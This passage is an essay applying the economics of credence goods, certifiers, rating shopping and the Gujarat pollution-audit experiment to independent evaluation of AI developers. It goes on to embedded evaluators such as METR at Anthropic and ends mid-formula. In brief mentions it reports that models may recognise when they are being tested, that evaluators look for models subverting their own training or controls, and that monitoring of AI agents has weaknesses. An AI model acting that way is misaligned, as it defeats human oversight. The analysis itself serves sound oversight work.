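The customer notices only undertreatment, because his car still doesn't run. After the other two, the car runs, but he has paid too much.

Two rules can restrain the expert. Liability means she has to fix the problem, so she can't undertreat. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment he got, so she can't overcharge. In theory either rule alone is enough, provided customers are alike and go through with the treatment once she has diagnosed them.

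Suppose the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one costs her 6. The customer is equally likely to need either one. A solved problem is worth 10 to him, and he gets 1.6 if he stays at home. Under liability alone, the expert always bills for the expensive treatment. Customers expect this and accept a price of up to 8. Since she collects 8 either way, she uses the cheap treatment whenever it is enough and saves 4. Every customer gets the right treatment, but half of the bills are false.

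Under verifiability alone, the expert prefers whichever treatment earns her more. If she charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, her margins are 4 and 2, so she will give everybody the cheap one. If she charges 6 and 10, both margins are 4 and she gains nothing by cheating. Customers who work this out will avoid experts with unequal margins, so experts should set prices that make their margins equal.

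### What 936 students did

Dulleck and colleagues used these numbers in their 2011 experiment, in which 936 students played sellers and customers for 16 rounds. Each market had liability, verifiability, both or neither. The researchers also varied whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation) and whether they could choose among four sellers (competition). The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved.

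| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability had very little effect. In the simplest markets with neither rule, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the customers who needed the expensive one. With verifiability, the share was 60%. Competition lowered prices by about two units, but no market without liability achieved even half of the possible gain.

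Verifiability failed because only about 4% of the price pairs gave sellers equal margins on the two treatments, while about 95% made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common pair, 6 and 8, would have split the gains evenly between an honest seller and her customer, but it gave the seller twice as much profit on the cheap treatment. Customers were also slow to learn that sellers cheated, partly because a customer who needed the cheap treatment could not be undertreated.

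Theory predicted that trade would stop in the simplest market with neither rule in force, yet 27% of the sellers there gave the right treatment in every round. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports a later explanation based on how much sellers care about their customers. Equal margins only make a seller indifferent between honesty and cheating, so a spiteful one will still cheat, whereas liability works whatever the seller's motives are.

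The pattern also appears when AI systems play the game. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sellers and customers. Liability again solved the problem, and verifiability did no better than having no rule. The AI customers looked at price levels and ignored margins. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human sellers could delegate their decisions to an AI system and choose its objective. Markets became much more efficient when customers could see that objective.

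A developer that lists the safety tests it ran gives the public something like verifiability. Outsiders can see which tests it chose but can't tell whether those were the tests the system needed. The experiments give little reason to expect such lists to make testing adequate.

### Dentists, taxis and insured computers

Field studies also find a lot of cheating. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe one in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another, more than half of the repairs garages made during undercover visits were unnecessary.

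Experts cheat more when somebody other than the customer pays. Athens taxi drivers overcharged 20% of ordinary passengers and 37% of those who mentioned that their employer would reimburse them. Austrian computer shops charged about €70 for a repair, and over 80% more when they heard that an insurer would cover it. Paying experts from a third party's budget can therefore encourage overcharging unless someone also controls the bill.

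Liability is also harder to impose in practice than in a laboratory. Some diseases have no adequate treatment, so a patient may stay ill despite having a good doctor. A repaired car may break down a month later for an unrelated reason. A court can enforce liability only if it can distinguish these cases from undertreatment.

Another remedy is to have one expert diagnose the problem and a different one treat it. In a laboratory test that the review describes, this reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain was a statistically insignificant 5%. An independent evaluator of AI systems is a separate diagnostician. It sells only the diagnosis, which removes one motive to cheat, but it still needs a reason to work carefully.

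### A certifier that reveals nothing

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors can earn a good profit without disclosing any information.

Suppose the quality of a good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Sellers know the quality of their goods, but buyers don't, so buyers pay the average quality they expect. Without a certifier, every seller gets 0.5. Now a certifier offers to test any good for a fee of 0.49 and to announce only that it has tested it. If all sellers accept, certified goods still sell for 0.5, which leaves each seller 0.01. Buyers assume that a seller who refuses is offering a good of the lowest quality, and they offer 0, so every seller is better off paying the fee. The certifier collects nearly all of the market's value without telling buyers anything about quality.

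A certifier has power over sellers because refusing its test looks bad. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that this power disappears if sellers don't know their own quality and buyers can see who took the test. Refusing then reveals nothing, so sellers refuse and keep their 0.5. But if buyers can't see who took the test, a certifier can profit even from uninformed sellers, because buyers suspect that a seller without a result is hiding a bad one. A thriving certification industry therefore doesn't prove that certificates are useful.

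AI developers fall between these cases, since they know a good deal about their systems but not everything. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models a monopoly certifier whose customers have similarly partial knowledge of their products. The certifier reveals everything the sellers already know by offering certificates at different prices, because each seller's choice shows how good she thinks her product is. But it does too little new testing. If it offered weak sellers an informative test, strong sellers would want it too, because they expect to do well on it, and the certifier would have to cut their fees to keep them on the more expensive certificate. The paper concludes that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to produce new information. For AI, this would mean paying for tests that a developer has not run itself.

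Certification can also improve the product. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that when sellers choose the quality of their goods, a certifier leads them to raise it, though not to the level they would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves.

Competition can break the uninformative monopoly. Suppose a rival certifier charges 0.1 and publishes the exact quality of every good it tests. A seller whose good has a quality of 0.9 now keeps 0.8 instead of nothing, and every seller whose good is worth more than 0.1 gains by switching. The goods left with the first certifier are worth 0.05 on average, so nobody will pay 0.5 for its certificate. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure in this way. The argument depends on the rival publishing every result, including those the seller dislikes.

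### The best of three honest ratings

If sellers can see their results before choosing which one to publish, extra certifiers make the public information worse. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators to score how well its system resists misuse, then publishes the highest score. The true score is 70. The evaluators are honest, but each makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points.

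The highest of three such scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the truth, so the published score will average 73.4. The inflation is 0.56 standard deviations with two evaluators, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten. The same effect inflated Arena scores when companies tested many versions privately, except that here the evaluators vary and the system stays the same. If the pass mark is 74, one evaluator would wrongly pass the system 16% of the time, and at least one of three would pass it 40% of the time. A developer that wants to look harmless can likewise publish the lowest score from tests of dangerous capabilities.

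Readers who know that the developer commissioned three ratings can subtract 0.85 standard deviations. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) shows that buyers who reason this carefully are hard to fool. In its example, a landowner can buy one report on sinkholes and another on how compact the soil is, and the land is fit for a house if either report is good. The engineer sets prices low enough that the owner always gains by secretly buying any report that buyers don't expect her to have. The owner therefore buys both. Buyers realise this, so if she shows them neither, they conclude that the land is unfit.

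These buyers know which reports are on sale and what they cost, but readers of AI evaluations often know neither. Even in the much simpler setting of the disclosure experiment by Jin and colleagues, people were too trusting when nothing was disclosed.

Credit ratings are the best-known case. Rating agencies grade how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the company that issues the bond usually chooses and pays them. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that published ratings can become inflated even when every agency is honest. Agencies disagree more about complex bonds than simple ones, so issuers of complex bonds have more to gain from shopping around for the highest rating. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of half a grade, the best of three is on average about 0.4 grades too high. With a standard deviation of two grades, it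 is about 1.7 grades too high. AI systems are at least as hard to rate as complex bonds, so developers could gain a lot by shopping for evaluators.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modeled agencies that may inflate ratings to win business, and some investors who take ratings at face value. Competition can then make the market less efficient because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Agencies also inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and a failure that would expose the inflation is less likely. Competition between certifiers improves information in Lizzeri's model but can damage it in this one, because issuers here can hide ratings they don't like.

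Some evidence suggests that the rating agencies' internal judgments were more accurate than the ratings they published. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of one agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront. An agency that has already received its fee has less to lose from an unwelcome rating, but the issuer still decides which agency to hire next time.

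### Auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. So they tested one in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories have had to commission an annual environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

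Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from inspecting the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

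Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were above the limit and only 19% were in that band. The auditors apparently wrote down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half, the treatment group, had their audits under new rules:

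1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

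Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. Across all pollutants, auditors at these plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued even under the new rules, where auditors put 39% of the particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

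About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the treatment group. The dirtiest plants had cut the most, and they also had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. More honest audits would probably have had less effect if the regulator had usually ignored them.

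Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone was probably not enough. The auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old rules, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost them an extra 26,000. If nobody had been checking, an auditor who cared only about money could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. But each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check, so an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one.

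### Who picks the evaluator, who pays and what they publish

The Gujarat rules settle practical questions that also arise in AI evaluation, starting with who picks the evaluator. If the developer picks, an evaluator has a reason to become known for leniency. A regulator could instead draw one at random from a list of qualified organisations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and a visit took about a day. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI systems, and they may need weeks of help from the developer. A developer that can't dismiss a strict evaluator can still delay that help. Random assignment is worth copying, but regulators also need to specify what access the evaluator gets and how soon.

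Central payment should transfer more easily. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay evaluators regardless of what they reported. The fee has to cover the evaluators' work, which is hard to price in advance because thorough elicitation can take a lot of computing power. Medical experiments in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review suggest that doctors tend to do too little when paid a flat sum per patient and too much when paid for each service. A reasonable compromise would be to pay a flat fee for the evaluator's staff and have the fund supply computing power separately, up to a published limit.

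To stop rating shopping, the fund or the regulator should register every evaluation before it starts and publish some result from each one. The developer can then hire as many evaluators as it likes. If all three scores in the earlier example are public, readers can average them, which removes the inflation and reduces the standard deviation of the error from 4 points to 2.3.

How much detail to publish depends on whether evaluation is voluntary. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on certification, notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory usually keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use.

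A voluntary label can be vague for a good reason. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) show that a certifier with a very precise test may charge so much that many sellers go uncertified, and that a coarser test that every seller takes can give buyers more information overall. They note that only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, while 96% of the dishwasher market has the Energy Star label. These markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison only illustrates the theory.

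If the law requires an evaluation, nobody can opt out, so the argument for a coarse grade is much weaker. A pass/fail grade also tracks capability gains poorly because it stays the same until a system crosses the threshold. Evaluators can publish a score and its uncertainty while withholding the details that would help someone build a weapon.

### Re-checking when nobody knows the true value

Re-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat rules to copy. Two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings of the particle concentration in a chimney's smoke. An AI system's capability has no comparable agreed value, because the result depends on how the evaluator elicits it.

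Suppose one evaluator reports that a system can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and a second gets it to complete 55%. If the second evaluator's successes are real, the first report was too low. But if the second gets only 30%, the first report may still be right, since the second evaluator may have done a worse job. In that case, a regulator who copied the Gujarat pay formula, which rewards agreement with the re-check, would penalise the better evaluator. It would be safer to pay re-checkers for finding capabilities the first evaluator missed, and to require them to prove each one with a recording others can inspect.

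Some parts of an evaluation have a true value that a re-checker can establish: whether the evaluator ran the tests it described, whether the logs match the published scores, and whether repeating a test on the same system gives about the same result. Re-checking is easier with AI than with factories because a chimney's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for a re-check months later. The re-checker should have no stake in the result. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks belonged to a separate class of auditors that could not compete to audit these plants.

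A regulator could also create cases where it already knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the regulator could commission models with hidden abilities and mix them in with the evaluators' ordinary work. An evaluator that found 6 of 10 hidden abilities would have a measured detection rate of 60%, though with so few trials the 95% interval would run from about 31% to 83%. The rate for real capabilities might be different, because planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than ones that arose in training. But an evaluator that regularly missed the planted ones would struggle to defend its other reports.

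The experiments suggest that who answers for errors matters a great deal, but liability is difficult to apply to an evaluator's conclusions. If an evaluator puts the chance of serious misuse at 3% and the misuse happens, the evaluator may have been wrong or unlucky, and a single case can't show which. Penalizing only missed dangers would also encourage evaluators to call every system dangerous, since they would face no penalty for false alarms. It is fairer to hold evaluators liable for their conduct, such as inventing a result, leaving out a test they had agreed to run, or hiding a finding the developer disliked. A court can judge that conduct from the records, even when nobody knows what the system can do.

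## Judging evaluators who work inside AI companies

An engineer in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions in a one-day visit. An AI evaluator, by contrast, needs the company's permission to see most of the evidence of how fast its models are improving, which is in training records, tests of unreleased models and the experience of staff. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer. Embedded evaluators in the full sense have access close to an employee's, but OpenAI's first agreements gave much less.

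Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests from outside are not enough. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have used it internally for months, and it could already have done harm there. Testing the model alone also can't show how well the company monitors it, and much of the risk depends on that monitoring. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the argument also holds for capability gains, because outsiders who see only public models can't tell how far ahead the internal ones are.

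### What the companies agreed to

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

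A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Six weeks from early December |
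| Access | Close to that of the company's risk-assessment team | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | No cash, but free use of Anthropic's models | No cash, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

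Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but still welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for anyone tracking capability gains. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models it can already use. The pilot also examines whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour, not how capable the models are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is also largely about behaviour rather than capability. It describes a team of six who will spend four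 months looking for models' attempts to subvert their own training or controls.

Both evaluators secured the right to describe their working conditions. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive an unredacted copy of its findings. But each staff member needs OpenAI's approval. This lets OpenAI screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

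The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of one part of the August report. The reviewers had read only a single document, written by Anthropic. Anthropic could veto the review and cut any passage, but it cut nothing. Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation by a team that had seen data a competitor would pay for, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from it.

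### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deeper investigation was METR's assessment of AI research acceleration, which is how much using AI to do the research speeds up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or a little over half a year of one person's time. They began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the assessment only partly tests the new arrangement.

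The team interviewed about fifteen employees. It saw measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

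METR had to establish whether progress had sped up and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. It measured the speed of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same kind of data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

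Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa attributes this judgment to most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for chance, assuming METR's preferred analysis is right. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate varies with the choice of analysis. The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgment that also draws on evidence METR could not publish. All three ranges lie above 1 but include values below 2, so the evidence that progress has sped up is considerably stronger than the evidence that it has doubled.

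When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first is right, 1.9 overstates the acceleration, and if the second is right, 1.4 is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

A small error in the old scores would be enough to produce the difference. On Anthropic's index, the recent trend is about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the models gained about 24 points between March 2024 and October 2025. If the scores at the end of that period were 4 points too low, the earlier gain would rise to 28 points, the following year's gain would fall from 29 to 25, and the ratio would drop to 1.4. This calculation uses only the end points, but it shows why readers should not treat 1.9 as precise.

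The baseline matters too. METR warned that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, in which case returning to a normal pace would look like acceleration. Anthropic's own threshold uses a stricter baseline, which Cotra explains is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. The figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would still be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

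Uncertainty about the speed compounds uncertainty about AI's share. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI has added 0.24 times the old pace, less than a third of the 0.8 in METR's central case. A regulator who wants to know how much AI has sped up progress therefore has a much less certain number than one who only wants to know whether progress is faster.

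METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a rival explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This limit is compatible with a large speed-up, as METR had pointed out in its review of the February report.

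### What a reader can check

Outsiders can check part of the argument about speed, because Epoch AI publishes its index and the release dates of public models are known. Anyone can use these to compare the older trend with the newer one. Scores for internal models are harder to verify, and they affect the result. According to Mowshowitz, including the more recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

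For most of the rest, the reader has to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that the public has to do so more than would be ideal. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

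The missing evidence matters most for forecasting AI progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A legislator deciding how quickly to act would want to know how hard METR looked and what it ruled out, but Anthropic removed those details, among others.

Mowshowitz infers that the index is only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the hidden part is stronger. That may be true, but secrecy alone is no reason to give the hidden evidence extra weight. METR wrote that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

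Regulators and the public should not count Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November as independent confirmation of METR's answer. The amendment replaced "may imminently meet" with a statement that Anthropic's threshold had been met. But METR and Anthropic drew on much of the same internal data, so an error in those data could mislead both. Confirmation would be stronger from someone who used different data, or who reanalysed the same data without seeing METR's answer first.

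METR also disclosed two problems with the investigation itself. One was that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The estimate of acceleration doesn't depend on the result, but a company that can withdraw a question has control over the investigation that a list of redactions wouldn't reveal. An evaluator should therefore always publish the questions it started with.

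The other problem was a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This is a reasonable precaution, though a reviewer can spot a biased argument more easily than a question nobody asked.

### Publishing the evidence or protecting it

Cotra, the METR researcher whose reading of the assessment appeared earlier, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She wrote that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend less effort on confirming them and more on producing new evidence. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could read the evidence and form their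 own judgment on difficult scientific questions instead of having to trust the evaluator's.

Cotra gives three reasons for publication. First, AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately with competitors is difficult. Second, outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, can't help set safety standards if they don't know what happens inside the companies. Third, if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, so a company can hire a friendly one without being found out.

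Cotra doesn't demand complete openness. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers of the acceleration assessment could not interpret its findings that well.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It says more generally that some information about its models is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The safety argument could still be valid even though Anthropic has an obvious commercial motive. If Anthropic has found a faster way to train models, publishing it could speed up the whole industry.

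Cotra's first reason counts against publishing evidence about algorithmic progress. Everyone gains if competitors copy a better way to monitor models, but Anthropic says it wants to prevent them from copying discoveries that speed up AI research, and people worried about the pace of AI should want to prevent that too. Her argument is therefore much stronger for evidence about safeguards. Her third reason applies equally to both kinds of evidence, because an evaluator can misread either.

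Readers can ask whether the company would have hidden the same kind of evidence if it had supported the opposite conclusion. A forecast of slower progress or a newly discovered bottleneck would probably be as sensitive as a forecast of faster progress. The categories in METR's table pass this test reasonably well. METR also says it could freely share its main conclusions, so the redactions hid only the reasons behind them.

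Some compromises would protect secrets while still letting someone check the evaluator. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report and publish only whether it agreed and how strongly. Anthropic could release the evidence after a year, when rivals would gain less from it, or replace exact figures with broad ranges. Legislators could also demand the full report, as Mowshowitz recommends to Congress.

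### Can METR stand up to Anthropic?

Amodei presented embedded evaluators as a way to verify promises about the pace of AI development, and pointed to a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to play that role.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to withdraw. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens to use their models, and Gyges values those tokens at millions of dollars. In the November assessment, METR used its free tokens mostly for data analysis.

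Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation that METR grew out of and financed a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was meant for METR from the start but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

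Gyges compares METR's roughly 35 employees with the thousands at Anthropic. The November assessment took half a person-year, which was enough to analyse a trend and interview fifteen people but would not be enough to monitor a company that is always training new models.

The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank can't send its government examiners away, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. METR noted in the assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had also warned in 2025 that its review practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them.

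Bank examiners and embedded evaluators also differ in what they publish. US regulators keep examination reports confidential, which is tolerable because they can act on what they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its only leverage is what it tells the public, so each redaction weakens it more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

The charge of dependence is harder to assess. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably pay for its own tokens. Lost access would be much harder to replace, and fear of losing it could make METR cautious even if none of its staff had friends at Anthropic.

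Yet METR has repeatedly published things Anthropic had reason to dislike, including critical reviews of the company's February and August risk reports. It has also reported weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. This record counts against the view that METR simply protects its friends.

A subtler bias is still possible. People who share a building and a profession may also share assumptions, such as that AI will soon automate most research, and may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit them. According to Mowshowitz, however, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so shared assumptions are a less likely explanation for the November result. An evaluator from outside this social circle would still be a useful check.

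Gyges is right that METR can't do the job of a bank regulator. But an investigator without legal powers can still find things out, as a journalist can. The assessment gave the public an estimate, a range and a list of missing evidence, none of which people would otherwise have had. Governments would be mistaken to treat it as a substitute for using their own powers.

### A scoring sheet

A reader can score an evaluator's report from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria. The table shows what earns a 2 on each criterion and how METR's assessment of Anthropic compares.

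| Criterion | Standard for 2 points | METR's assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The evaluator chose its questions and saw all the relevant evidence | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews, but restricted access to systems and models, and Anthropic dropped one check | 1 |
| Independence | The evaluator has no financial or personal ties to the company, which can't end its work | No fee, and METR disclosed the job offer, but it has social ties, free tokens and access that Anthropic can revoke | 1 |
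| Redactions disclosed | Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, why, and whether it mattered | METR gave all three | 2 |
| Method shown | Another team could repeat the analysis | Partly possible for the index trend, but not for AI's share or the bottlenecks | 1 |
| Record of unwelcome findings | The evaluator has published several results that the companies had reason to dislike | Criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, and weaknesses in monitoring at two companies | 2 |

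METR scores 7 out of 10 in total, but the separate scores are more useful. It gets full marks for disclosing redactions, even though Anthropic redacted a great deal, because the criterion is whether readers know what is missing. It loses points on method. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point about the October arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

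How much the scores matter depends on the claim. Public data can help show whether Anthropic's progress has sped up, so METR's ties matter less for that claim. Readers have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment about whether AI caused 80% of the speed-up, so the scores for independence and method deserve much more weight there.

Readers can fill in part of the sheet before an evaluator publishes anything. Transluce can earn at most 1 point for access at OpenAI, because OpenAI decides on every request for more. It should earn full marks for disclosure if it keeps its promise to list those requests and OpenAI's answers. If its report omits the list, readers should ask why.

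## What regulators can demand and test themselves

METR worked inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. A government can change those terms by law. It can require a company to hand over information, call executives to answer questions, and run its own tests on the company's models. It can also estimate capability from a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training.

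| Route | What it reveals | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Which models are probably among the most capable | Very low | Capability rises while the proxy stays the same |
| Compelled disclosure | What the developer knows about its own systems | Low for the state, higher for the developer | The developer gives a vague answer, or never ran the test |
| Government testing | What a system does when outside specialists try to bring out its best | High, because it needs scarce staff, computing power and secure facilities | The test misses an ability, or the developer withholds the model |
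| Questioning under legal power | Reasons, decisions and contradictions with earlier statements | Little money but a lot of preparation | The questioners don't know what to ask, or can't punish a refusal |

### Counting training operations

Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and lawmakers use that number to decide which developers have legal duties. A common estimate is

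operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

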